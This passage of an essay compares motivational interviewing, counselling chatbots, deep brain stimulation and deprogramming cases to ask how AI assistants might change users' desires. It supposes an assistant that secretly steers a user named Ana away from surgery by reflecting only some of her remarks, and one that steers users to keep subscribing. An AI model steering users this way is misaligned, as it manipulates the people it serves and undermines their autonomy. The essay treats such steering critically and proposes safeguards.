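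### How the method works

Motivational interviewing is for people who want to change but also want to stay as they are. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), published by the US government's agency for addiction and mental health, notes that people who misuse drugs or alcohol often know the risks already. If a counsellor argues for change, the client tends to argue against it, so the counsellor tries to get the client to make the case for change instead. Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, call this guiding and place it between directing people and following them. A tourist's guide doesn't choose the destination, but doesn't just trail behind the tourist either.

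Counsellors listen for "change talk", which is anything the client says in favour of changing, and "sustain talk", which is anything they say in favour of carrying on. They encourage change talk and try not to prompt sustain talk. The conversation has four stages, and the counsellor can return to an earlier one at any time:

- **Engaging:** she builds trust, mostly by listening.
- **Focusing:** she and the client agree on a particular change to discuss.
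- **Evoking:** she draws out the client's own reasons for making it.
- **Planning:** once the client seems ready, they work out what to do.

Suppose Tom saw a counsellor a year before he asked his assistant for new desires, when he was still unsure about quitting smoking. She asks what brought him in, and he says his wife is worried about his health. They agree to talk about his smoking and leave his poor sleep for another day.

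She then asks what concerns him about smoking. Tom says that a cigarette is the only real break he gets at work, but that on Sunday he couldn't keep up with his wife on a hill. The counsellor has to choose which of these to reflect back. She says, "You couldn't keep up with her," and doesn't mention the break at work. If she had said, "Those breaks matter to you," he would probably have told her more about them. Instead he says that Sunday frightened him, and adds that he has tried to quit twice and was miserable both times.

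She would seem not to be listening if she ignored his misery, so she reflects both remarks and puts the reason for change last: "Quitting made you miserable, and Sunday frightened you." Tom says he would love to run up that hill one day. She asks what else would be different if he quit. When she sums up, she includes the hill, the fright and the wish to run, briefly mentions the failed attempts, and leaves out the breaks. Tom has now heard about the hill several times, from himself and from her, but about the breaks only once, from himself. She then asks whether she has left anything out, which gives him a chance to bring up the breaks again.

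If Tom backs away when she turns to planning, she should drop the plan. *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (Miller and Rollnick, 2009) describes a trial in which the manual required counsellors to end the session with a plan, whether or not the client was ready. About two-thirds of the clients became more committed as the session went on, and they stayed almost entirely off drugs for the next year. The others lost their commitment when planning began and went on using drugs, although about half as often as before.

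Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, attribute the method's effects partly to the counsellor's empathy and partly to a technical component. Gates, Phythian and Britt (2026), in *From Persuasion to Partnership*, explain that the technical component relies on people becoming more committed to changing when they voice their own reasons for it. Older research in social psychology similarly found that people who argue for a position on something that matters to them, without obviously being forced to, tend to move towards that position.

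### How well it works

The effects are small and fade quickly. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023) combines 93 randomised trials with 22,776 participants. Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence. The table gives the effects on drug and alcohol use in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour motivational interviewing. "Unclear" marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

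| Compared with | Straight after | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 (unclear) |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07 (unclear) | 0.12 | 0.06 (unclear) |
| Assessment and feedback | Not measured | 0.09 (unclear) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 (unclear) | 0.05 (unclear) | 0.08 (unclear) | 0.03 (unclear) |

An effect of 0.48 would put the average counselled person ahead of about 68% of untreated people, and an effect of 0.12 would put them ahead of about 55%. The reviewers had moderate confidence in the two results of 0.24 and low or very low confidence in the other results in the table. They judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias. The estimate for the period straight after treatment has shrunk as evidence has accumulated, from 0.79 in the previous version of the review, *Motivational interviewing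 for substance abuse* (2011).

If this counselling works by making people want to change, those who receive it should say they are readier to change than those who don't. Five trials compared readiness in counselled and untreated people and found no clear difference. The evidence is very uncertain, but it offers little support for the idea that a few sessions reshape what people want.

The research on smoking would encourage Tom even less. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people to quit smoking?* (2019) covers 37 trials with more than 15,000 smokers and concludes that there is too little evidence to tell. Counselled smokers were 0.84 times as likely to quit as untreated ones, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12. They were 1.24 times as likely to quit as smokers given other kinds of support, with a range from 0.91 to 1.69. More intensive counselling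 seemed to work better than less intensive counselling, but the advantage disappeared when the reviewers left out the trials at risk of bias.

Results for other habits are similar. *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes* finds that the method helps people exercise more for up to a year, though the effect shrinks over that time, with no evidence of a benefit afterwards. *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* gathers 155 comparisons from earlier reviews. Only 11 of them provide even moderate-quality evidence of a benefit, and most of those benefits last less than six months.

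Advocates can point to a much larger literature, with more than 2,000 controlled trials by Miller and Rollnick's count. Some of the trials may also have tested poor imitations of the method. But trained humans have mostly achieved modest, temporary changes, which should temper both hopes and fears that an AI could transform people just by listening selectively.

### When a counsellor may steer

In *Motivational Interviewing* (1994), Miller discusses the ethics of the method. The ethical problem typically arises when a therapist thinks someone needs to change and that person disagrees. The therapist could do nothing or resort to coercion. Miller presents motivational interviewing as a middle way, in which the therapist brings out the conflict between what people do and what they value more deeply. Tom's counsellor does this when she mentions his smoking alongside his wish to keep up with his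 wife.

Eighteen years later, Miller asked in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* (2012) when a counsellor should not steer a client at all. His clearest case is a client deciding whether to have children, which he considers none of his business. He is a little more inclined to steer a teenager towards using condoms. He would certainly steer a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine, especially at an addiction clinic, where people expect it. He also leans towards steering a drunk driver, who endangers other people.

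Miller recommends a test from his colleague Terri Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works on her feet ten hours a day and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, then asks whether she would mind if the counsellor had no opinion about what the client should do. She would mind very much if the client were a sex offender considering new victims, but probably not at all if the client were wondering whether to have a baby.

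The test is a good reminder that staying neutral can also be wrong, but it measures what the public will tolerate, which may differ from what is good for the client. UNC School of Medicine (2025) lists situations in which counsellors might think it wrong to steer, including an adult who may donate a kidney to a relative, a woman considering an abortion and a homeless man who is comfortable living on the street. Many waitresses would probably want the homeless man to move indoors. The list also includes a woman whom a court has sent for treatment after a third conviction for drunk driving, although Miller would be inclined to steer a drunk driver.

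In both the children and kidney cases, the right answer depends heavily on what the person cares about. The potential donor also takes a risk for somebody else's benefit, so a counsellor who steered her would be deciding how much she should sacrifice. Ana's choice of career is similar. Whether a one-in-five chance of becoming a surgeon is worth years of effort depends mostly on how much she wants it, and nobody is in danger if she tries.

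Staying neutral takes work. Miller recommends a "decisional balance", in which the counsellor gives equal attention to the arguments on each side when she asks questions, reflects the client's words back, praises and sums up. Otherwise she may steer the client by accident. Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, denied rewarding some kinds of statement over others, but his student Charles Truax analysed transcripts of Rogers's sessions and found that he did. AI may also steer people by accident, since Rahman and colleagues found that chatbots shifted people's priorities even when instructed not to advocate any value.

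A counsellor with a stake in the outcome should not use the method. Miller and Rollnick wrote in 2009 that it would be unethical to use it to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or persuade people to take part in research. In the 2023 edition of their book, they acknowledge that people have used some of the method's skills for their own ends, and they make the client's best interest the "prime directive". SAMHSA also puts the client's needs before those of the counsellor or the organisation.

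The rule is probably so strict because clients cannot easily check what the counsellor is doing. Tom can judge an argument that smoking is bad for him, but he is unlikely to notice that the counsellor never asked about his breaks at work. He has to trust that she left them out for his sake. If the clinic earned a bonus for every smoker who signed up for its nicotine patches, he would have less reason to trust her.

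### Whether selective listening is hidden pressure

Miller's 1994 paper considers what people might mean by calling the method manipulative. They might mean that it changes behaviour effectively, but so does good teaching. They might also mean that it changes people who never asked to change, or that it may work on people in ways they don't immediately see. Ana could make the last two complaints about her assistant.

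*Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* (Black and Helgason, 2018) develops the objection in a difficult case. Some dying patients are unsure whether to tell their families how ill they are. Relatives who have time to prepare for a death tend to suffer less afterwards, so a hospital might want to encourage patients to tell them. A counsellor could do this by reflecting back a patient's reasons for telling the family and not responding to the reasons for silence. The patient might then decide without properly considering good reasons to keep quiet, such as a long estrangement.

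Miller and Rollnick reply that the method cannot create a motive, because it only draws out the person's own arguments for change. On this view, a patient who deep down doesn't want to tell the family won't do so.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because most people have some reason to do almost anything. Ana probably has several reasons to want a quieter life, and she may mention them when she is tired. A counsellor who responded to every one of them and ignored her love of surgery would still be using only Ana's own words. The method's inventors also believe that people move towards whatever they hear themselves argue for. If they are right, the counsellor strengthens the motives she selects as well as revealing them, and she could have selected others.

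Black and Helgason also consider the defence that people can evidently resist the method, since it often fails even when skilled counsellors use it. They answer that some people's resistance doesn't show that nobody was manipulated. To find out whether a particular patient was manipulated, we would need to know what the patient valued before the counselling started, and usually nobody has recorded this.

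*Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing* also gives a practical reason not to push too hard, arguing that counsellors who press patients for ever more change talk are likely to get worse results because patients feel controlled. This may limit abuse of the method by clumsy counsellors, but a subtle one could press patients without making them feel controlled.

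Black and Helgason conclude that neutral counselling is ethically preferable, other things being equal. But they think it is so difficult that steering may be acceptable if the counsellor is open about her aims and methods and the patient consents. They are unsure whether consent would excuse any remaining manipulation. They are more confident that promising neutrality and then steering is itself a violation of the patient's autonomy.

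This conclusion depends mostly on openness, and Tom's counsellor could be open without giving up much. She could tell him at the start that she hopes he will quit and will ask mainly about his reasons for quitting. He could then bring up his breaks at work himself if he thought she was neglecting them.

### Trials of counselling chatbots

Language models can already imitate the method well. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot called MIBot in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a prompt that engineers and experienced clinicians refined together. The researchers paid 106 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day to talk with it once, typically for about 19 minutes. A week later, participants' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

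The study had no control group, so the chatbot may not have caused all of the rise. Ali and colleagues had selected mostly people with low confidence, whose ratings would probably have risen anyway. Confidence is also different from desire, so Tom might feel surer that he could quit and still crave cigarettes as much as ever.

An automated assessment found that 98% of MIBot's remarks followed the method's standards, a higher share than for human counsellors. Participants gave it good ratings for empathy, but lower ones than human counsellors typically receive. If empathy is half of what makes the method work, following the standards this closely may not be enough.

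*New Doc on the Block*, a review of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing, found 15 studies, most of them early tests of prototypes. Only three were randomised. One compared a chatbot for smokers with a neutral chatbot. The other two used a confrontational chatbot as the comparison, so even a better result would not show that the chatbot being tested helps more than no counselling.

Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) describe a larger randomised trial, on relationships, in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*. They assigned 130 people to a single session with the chatbot and 128 to a writing task about seeing a conflict differently. They report significant improvements on 13 of 14 measures, including satisfaction with the relationship. A writing task is a sensible comparison, because people may feel better about a quarrel just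 from thinking it through. But a single session provides little evidence about the effects of an assistant that someone uses every day.

Researchers were still working on the basics in 2026. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of concept. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training Chinese-language models makes their replies follow the method more closely. That is worth measuring, but motivational interviewing seems to do little for smokers when human counsellors use it, so a chatbot could follow the method perfectly and still not help Tom quit.

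### Which safeguards carry over

Human counsellors work under constraints that an AI assistant may lack:

| Safeguard | Human counsellor | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Many take years to become proficient | A developer can supply the technique in a prompt |
| Supervision | A supervisor can score recorded sessions | Software can check every reply, if the developer sets it up |
| Length | Usually one to four sessions of about an hour | Possibly every day for years |
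| Liability | A licensed counsellor can lose the licence | The company may face claims, but has no professional licence to lose |
| Stake in the outcome | Should have none | The developer may earn more if the person keeps using it |

An AI counsellor could be supervised better than a human one. In MIBot, a second copy of GPT-4o checks each reply before the smoker sees it and has the system rewrite any that might do harm, for instance by suggesting a cigarette. This wouldn't catch one-sided listening, since each reply could be harmless by itself. But Ali and colleagues also built software that classifies what the counsellor and the client say. A developer could adapt it to count how often an assistant picks up Ana's remarks in favour of surgery and how often it picks up her remarks against. A large gap would be a warning that the assistant was steering her, even if nobody intended it.

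The assistant's lack of a time limit is more worrying. Counselling ends after a few hours, and the effect then wears off unless clients keep it up themselves. An assistant could renew the effect every morning. Nobody has shown that this would produce larger changes, but the small effects in the trials don't rule that out. Tom's assistant could agree with him on how many sessions to spend on smoking, and after those discuss it only if he raised it.

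The rule against having a stake should not bar every commercial assistant from using the method, because private counsellors charge fees too. It should apply only when whoever does the steering gains from the direction in which the client moves. If the developer earns the same whether or not Tom smokes, its assistant can help him quit much as a paid counsellor could. But an assistant sponsored by a maker of nicotine patches should not steer him towards patches.

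Almost every developer benefits when people keep using its product, so an assistant should never use these techniques on questions such as whether Tom should renew his subscription or talk to it in the evenings instead of to his wife. If he says he is thinking of cancelling, it shouldn't pick out his reasons for staying and reflect them back to him.

With Ana, the assistant should have started by asking whether she wanted to discuss her career. As SAMHSA puts it, "It is not a change goal until the client says so." If she did, it could have asked what draws her to surgery as readily as what puts her off, and included both in its summary. With Leila, it could follow the steps that Gates and colleagues describe for giving advice. It would ask what she already knows about studying, then whether she would like to hear more, and tell her only if she agreed. Then it would ask what she thought of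 it, and accept it if she said she still wasn't interested.

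## Monitoring changed personality: brain stimulation and psychiatric treatment

The effects of counselling are mostly small and tend to fade. Some medical treatments change people much more, often unintentionally, and doctors have had to work out how to notice and respond to these changes. The most striking cases come from deep brain stimulation.

Surgeons implant electrodes in the patient's brain and connect them under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator near the collarbone. Glannon's *Stimulating brains, altering minds* explains that doctors can adjust the current, switch it off or remove the electrodes, whereas surgery that destroys brain tissue can do permanent damage. Some hospitals offer stimulation as standard care for advanced Parkinson's disease. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert's *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*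 (2017) reports that in psychiatry it was an accepted treatment only for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) that had resisted everything else. Researchers were also trying it for depression, addiction and anorexia. Nobody knows exactly how the current alters brain activity, so its effects on a particular patient's mind are hard to predict.

### The man who chose to be manic

Leentjens had earlier described a 62-year-old Dutchman with Parkinson's disease in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Three years after the man's operation, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his judgment came back but he could no longer get out of bed, and no setting gave him both sound judgment and mobility.

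He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself reasonably well. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent then. He chose the ward and was legally committed there at his own request.

This man agreed to treatment that would take away his judgment, whereas some people with bipolar disorder sign self-binding directives agreeing to treatment that should restore theirs. Glannon compares his decision to the instructions people leave in case they develop dementia, but points out that he lost his competence at once and that his doctors could restore it at any time. Glannon therefore thinks they had to offer to switch the stimulator off later, so that he could reconsider while competent. If he had competently refused that offer in advance, they would have to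 respect his decision.

The last part seems too deferential. When the man chose, he could not know how another year of mania would affect his finances or friendships, and a pause would only confine him to bed for a short time. His doctors could respect his choice of the ward and still strongly urge him to keep a date for reconsidering it.

### New tastes and old marriages

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a happier patient, Mr. B., who had lived with OCD for 46 of his 59 years. Within six months of starting stimulation, with some behavioural therapy added, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and assertive and began calling himself "Mr. B. II".

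Around that time he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He had never been a great music lover, and for decades had mildly preferred the Rolling Stones. Now he bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he listened to almost nothing else. But whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

Mantione and colleagues think this points to a direct causal link. They also suggest that the songs may have suited his new confidence, since he liked to imagine himself as the hero of a film while listening to them. Both explanations could be right, because the confidence also came from the treatment. But this is only one patient, and the paper reports no test in which doctors switched the current on and off without telling him.

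Mr. B. had consented to treatment for OCD, and nobody could have warned him that it would make him a fan of Johnny Cash. He had no complaint about the change. But the case shows that a treatment aimed at one desire can change another that nobody is monitoring, and this could also happen to Tom.

Other patients got the improvement they had hoped for and were still unhappy. In 2006, Schüpbach and colleagues reported that some people with Parkinson's disease moved much better after the operation but felt estranged from themselves and had trouble at work and in their marriages. Agid, Schüpbach and colleagues thought these problems came mainly from the difficulty of returning to family and working life, and only indirectly from the operation. A woman who has spent ten years nursing her husband may not know how to live with him once he no longer needs it. Doctors have noticed something similar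 after epilepsy surgery and call it the "burden of normality". If most of Tom's friendships depend on cigarette breaks, he could have the same difficulty without any change in his character.

### How often stimulation changes people

Cases this memorable can give a false idea of what usually happens. In 2018, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argued that ethicists had written a great deal about stimulation changing personality, based on very few first-hand studies. Of the 64 such studies they reviewed, 43 did not support a direct link between stimulation and personality change. They also worried that unfounded claims might frighten patients away from an effective treatment. Critics replied that the review gave too little detail about the 43 studies for anyone to judge their quality.

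Even when a patient's personality changes, the cause is hard to identify. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* points out that Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can both alter mood and personality. Doctors usually reduce those drugs after the operation, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the possible causes. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) doubt that even the trials Gilbert's group wanted would show whether stimulation directly changes people.

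The best recent evidence is fairly reassuring. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, asked people with Parkinson's disease to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Many chose traits such as humour, optimism or friendliness. Each patient and someone close to them rated how strongly the patient showed these characteristics before surgery and six and 12 months afterwards. In the 49 pairs who completed the study, average ratings rose among both the patients and the people close to them.

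Four patients reported a substantial loss in at least one of their three characteristics after six months, while 23 reported a substantial gain. The people close to them saw losses in four patients and gains in 21. The improvements were not clearly linked to how much better the patients moved.

The study came from a single hospital and had no comparison group without surgery. Its main questions were also better at detecting losses than additions. Mr. B., for example, probably would not have listed his indifference to Johnny Cash among the things he feared losing. Merner and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking how much the patient's thoughts, feelings and actions had changed overall since the illness began.

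Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, report less favourable results. They asked 17 patients with stimulators, typically four years into treatment, how they had changed. Twelve thought they had become less outgoing, and 14 of their 17 close relatives thought they had become more anxious or emotionally unstable. But recollections are less reliable than ratings made before treatment, and Parkinson's disease gets worse over four years. The study also included 15 patients who received a drug through a pump instead of stimulation. Eleven of their relatives also reported more emotional instability, so stimulation may not be the cause.

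Interviews suggest that some changes are temporary and others last. *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* reports that a few patients became impulsive, irritable, euphoric or withdrawn, in some cases only for the first weeks or months. Overall, the evidence supports monitoring every patient more than it supports refusing the treatment, since serious changes seem uncommon but nobody can predict who will have one.

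### Drugs and psychotherapy

Drugs for depression can also change personality, but this is hard to measure because a depressed person is likely to describe themselves as anxious and unsociable. If they give more cheerful answers once they feel better, their personality may not have changed.

In *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), Tang and colleagues tried to separate personality change from improvement in depression. They randomly assigned 240 depressed adults to the antidepressant paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. The placebo group's depression improved by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism, the general tendency to feel anxious and upset, fell by only 0.18, a drop that could be due to chance. They then compared people on paroxetine with people on the placebo whose depression had improved equally. Those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change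 in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion.

So the drug seems to affect personality separately from its effect on depression. Tang and colleagues suggest that it may relieve depression partly by changing personality, because its advantage over the placebo in treating depression was no longer clear once they adjusted for the change in neuroticism. Cognitive therapy also changed personality more than the placebo did, but its extra effect on neuroticism may just have reflected the improvement in depression.

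Later results are mixed. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* found that paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than a placebo after allowing for the psychological symptoms of depression. But *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* tested a similar drug on healthy relatives of depressed people and found no major direct effect on neuroticism. These volunteers were already not very neurotic, so there was less to reduce. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, neuroticism fell in both groups within six weeks, and the psilocybin group also became less introverted.

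*A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention*, by Brent Roberts and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence, combining 207 studies, mostly of clinical treatments. Traits changed by 0.37 standard deviations over an average of 24 weeks, which researchers usually call a small to medium effect. Oldt (2017), in *Mental health treatment improves personality*, reports that emotional stability improved most and that the kind of therapy made little difference. People with anxiety disorders changed most and people with substance use disorders least, which is discouraging for Tom. In about 50 of the studies, researchers followed people well past the end of treatment, and the changes seemed to last.

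*Personality Change Through Arts Education* objects that most of these studies did not assign people to treatment at random, and that journals may have been more willing to publish successes. But Roberts and colleagues found similar changes in the true experiments. A therapy could also make everyone in a group calmer without changing who is more anxious than whom. *Personality Traits and Psychopathology Over the Course of Six Months* cites another meta-analysis in which patients' positions relative to others stayed very stable. Roberts says that treatment does not turn introverts into extraverts.

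### Whether treatment restores a self or makes a new one

People who benefit from stimulation often say that it made them feel like themselves again. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* describes interviews with six patients and five caregivers before the operation and nine months after stimulation began. Patients who improved felt reconnected with the person they had been before the illness, though still far from the person they wanted to be. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises an earlier study of 11 patients with Parkinson's and their caregivers, in which some patients said something similar.

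This account works only if the patient has an earlier self to return to. Mr. B. fell ill at about 13, so he had no healthy adult self to recover, and he called the result a new version of himself. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that in OCD a change in the person may be part of the recovery, because someone with fewer obsessions is freer to do what they want. Doctors treating only a tremor would probably regard the same change as a side effect.

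The philosopher Kraemer raises another possibility, that the Dutch patient may have felt authentic when manic and alienated without the current. On this reading, the stimulation revealed who he was. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative, because Kraemer relies on her interpretation of the case and not on anything the patient said. Glannon's simpler explanation is that the man accepted the mania because he could not bear being unable to move.

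Even if the man had said that he felt more himself when manic, that would be weak evidence about which state was really him, since he might have said the opposite with the stimulator off. Mr. B.'s taste in music changes when the battery runs flat, but he seems equally sincere both times, so it is hard to see how anyone could tell which is the real Mr. B.

Leentjens and colleagues suggest a more useful approach. They distinguish being literally the same individual from having the same life story, values, habits and roles. Almost everyone has to revise these at some point, for instance after a divorce or the death of a partner. They would judge a change by whether patients experience it as disruptive or liberating.

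This avoids having to identify a true self, but it depends on asking people at the right time. A manic man may feel free while he runs up debts, and Ana would probably find her new lack of ambition a relief. The Dutch doctors therefore asked their patient while the stimulation was off. That state wasn't neutral either, because a man who has just lost the use of his body may be desperate. Glannon replies that desperation does not by itself make someone incompetent, and the man at least had enough judgment to compare the two lives.

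### When patients and their families disagree

In Scharfenort and colleagues' study, eight of the 17 patients with stimulators thought they had become more agreeable, meaning kinder and more trusting. Seven relatives thought the patient had become less agreeable, although the paper's abstract gives the number as four. Patients and relatives differed more clearly on this trait than on any other.

Either patients or their relatives could be wrong. Patients may not notice how they treat other people. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, which concerns stimulators that adjust themselves, reports that researchers worried about patients who don't recognise that their mental state is harming them. But relatives have their own interests. A husband who did as he was told while ill may seem disagreeable once he starts arguing again. One caregiver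 told interviewers that a man who had never cried at films now did so straight away, which is not obviously a change for the worse.

Relatives are often the best witnesses to changes in a patient's temper or spending, and doctors should take their reports seriously even when the patient denies them. But a competent patient still makes the decision about treatment. Likewise, if Tom's wife says that he has become short-tempered since he started his programme, the assistant should raise it with him. Neither her disapproval nor her approval of how he has changed would entitle the assistant to alter the programme without his agreement.

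### What an AI developer could copy

Most of what doctors do to monitor these changes needs no electrodes:

| Practice | In medicine | With an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Measure beforehand | Merner and colleagues' patients named what they most feared losing | Tom could do the same before he starts |
| Ask people close to the person | Care partners gave their own ratings | Possible if Tom agrees |
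| Measure mood separately | Tang and colleagues compared people whose depression had improved equally | Possible in a trial with a comparison group |
| Reverse the change and ask again | Doctors switch the stimulator off | The assistant can stop, but the change may remain |
| Agree in advance who decides | The patient decides while competent, after discussion with the medical team | Tom decides, and can say beforehand what should prompt a pause |

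Tom might say that he most fears losing his sense of humour, his patience with his children and his evenings with friends who smoke. He and his wife could rate all three before the programme and again after six months. The assistant should also ask an open question about anything new, since people can't list changes they haven't imagined. Tom could agree that the programme would stop if any rating fell sharply, until he had talked it over with someone.

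Ana's assistant could not do any of this without revealing what it was doing. A developer that secretly changes people therefore also gives up the best way to find out whether it is harming them.

Reversal is the hardest practice to copy. When one patient in an OCD trial developed an abnormally high mood, doctors adjusted the stimulator and the mood subsided, so they learned both what had caused it and how to stop it. The effects of conversation can't be turned off this way. Changes people make in psychotherapy often outlast it, and if Ana stopped using her assistant, her old ambition might not return as Mr. B.'s taste for the Rolling Stones did. If it did return after a month, that would suggest that the assistant had been suppressing it. But if she still wanted a quieter life, that could be because the assistant's influence had lasted.

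Even a real off switch leaves many problems unsolved. The Dutch patient still had debts after the stimulator was turned down, and Glannon mentions reports of depression returning when doctors switched the current off. If Ana let the medical school deadline pass while her assistant was steering her, recovering her ambition in the spring would not get her a place that year.

The nearest substitute for switching a change off may be a good record of what the person wanted before it. A developer could invite people to describe what they want and why in their own words, and store the record where the assistant cannot edit it. Ana could later read hers alongside the conversations, see why she had wanted surgery, and decide whether she had an answer to those reasons, though reading them would not restore her old desire.

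Developers should also consider who controls the settings. Leentjens and colleagues note that patients can stop taking a drug or ignore a therapist's advice, but depend largely on a doctor to adjust a stimulator. Ana can close the app, as a patient can stop taking a drug, but only the company can see or change the instructions that make it favour other careers. The company could give her a page that lists every desire the assistant is trying to change, with a way to turn each attempt off.

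A company can also alter the assistant itself by updating the model for everyone overnight. Leentjens and colleagues expect doctors to check that a patient understands and accepts each adjustment to the treatment. If an update halfway through Tom's programme would change how the assistant works on his desires, the company should tell him first and let him refuse.

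## Recognising abuse: deprogramming and conversion therapy

Mr. B.'s doctors changed his taste in music by accident, but other people have deliberately tried to change someone's faith or sexuality. Most professionals now condemn two such practices, deprogramming and conversion therapy. Both are relevant to AI developers because many of the people responsible were worried parents or trained therapists who sincerely believed they were acting for the person's own good.

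### Abducting converts

In the early 1970s, many young Americans joined new religious groups such as the Children of God and the Unification Church. Ted Patrick, who worked in community relations for the state of California, became alarmed in 1971 when members of the Children of God approached his son. He visited the group and decided that it was programming its recruits, and families were soon paying him to get their children back. He and his helpers seized recruits, often legal adults, and argued with them for days in a locked room until they gave up their faith. Patrick called this deprogramming. Courts convicted him more than once for holding people against their will.

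The legal scholar Richard Delgado gave the families their best-known defence in 1977. He argued that recruits never have knowledge and capacity at the same time. When they first meet the group, they can think clearly but don't know what they are joining, because recruiters hide it. By the time they find out, the group's methods have weakened their ability to refuse, so they may accept every step without giving informed consent. Delgado therefore thought the state could intervene, for instance through a court-appointed guardian. *Religious Movements, the State, and the Law* lists other proposals from the period, including making it a crime to destroy someone's free will.

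Delgado's argument fits Ana's situation well. At first she could have objected to the steering, but she didn't know about it. If she finds out later, she may by then no longer want to be a surgeon.

Critics doubted that religious groups had this much power. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church in Britain and found that about nine in ten people who attended its workshops did not join. This is hard to reconcile with irresistible mind control, although recruiters may have deceived those who joined. Even if a group obtained someone's consent unfairly, that alone doesn't entitle her parents to lock her up.

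### A daughter who cooperated and then left

In *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court considered what a person's later cooperation proves. Susan Jungclaus Peterson was a 21-year-old student who had joined a group called The Way. She sold her car, worked as a waitress to fund her contributions and became tired, pale and irritable. In May 1976 her father collected her from college and, instead of taking her home, drove her to a house in Minneapolis where Kathy Mills, a self-styled deprogrammer, was waiting.

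At first Peterson lay curled up with her fingers in her ears, crying, while her father begged her to listen. By the third day she was friendly and talkative. Over the next two weeks she played softball, went roller-skating and flew to Ohio, where she spoke to an FBI agent without mentioning being held against her will. On the sixteenth day, her parents asked her to sign a paper releasing them from liability. She refused, waved down a police car, went back to her fiancé and The Way, and then sued.

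The jury rejected Peterson's claim of false imprisonment but found Mills and the owner of the house liable for inflicting emotional distress, and ordered them to pay a total of $10,000 in punitive damages. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The majority thought The Way had probably damaged Peterson's ability to consent, and that she recovered it only after three days of deprogramming, when she seemed like her old self. They therefore treated her later cooperation as decisive, even for those first three days.

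This ruling has the circularity problem. The judges discounted Peterson's loyalty to The Way because the group's methods had produced it, but they accepted her cooperation with the deprogrammers even though the deprogramming had produced it. They also gave little weight to her return to The Way. If she was her old self again by the third day, then she was her old self when she went back. The group sent her to a lawyer, so the decision to sue may not have been entirely her own, but the same doubt applies to what she did under her parents' supervision.

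Justice Wahl, dissenting, pointed out that Peterson's father admitted taking her to the basement against her will. She had screamed and pleaded to leave, and she testified that Mills threatened to have her committed to a state hospital. Justice Otis added that someone in her position might give in because she was exhausted, or only until she recovered her composure. He also objected that the ruling let parents act on their own opinion of an adult's judgment, without asking a professional or a court.

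Later cases supported the dissenters' worry. In *Eilers v. Coy* (1984), a federal district court in Minnesota ruled that deprogrammers had falsely imprisoned William Eilers in 1982. Eilers had pretended to cooperate in the hope of escaping, and the judge did not accept this as consent.

Jason Scott, an 18-year-old Pentecostal in Washington State, did the same. In 1991 his mother hired Rick Ross to get him out of his church, and Ross's team held him in a house for five days. Scott pretended that they had convinced him, and anyone who surveyed him then would have recorded a successful deprogramming. When they took him out to a restaurant, he slipped away and called the police. A criminal jury acquitted Ross, but in 1995 a civil jury awarded Scott $875,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. Ross owed $2.5 million of the punitive damages, two of his helpers owed $250,000 each,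 and the Cult Awareness Network, whose volunteer had referred Scott's mother to Ross, owed $1 million. The network went bankrupt.

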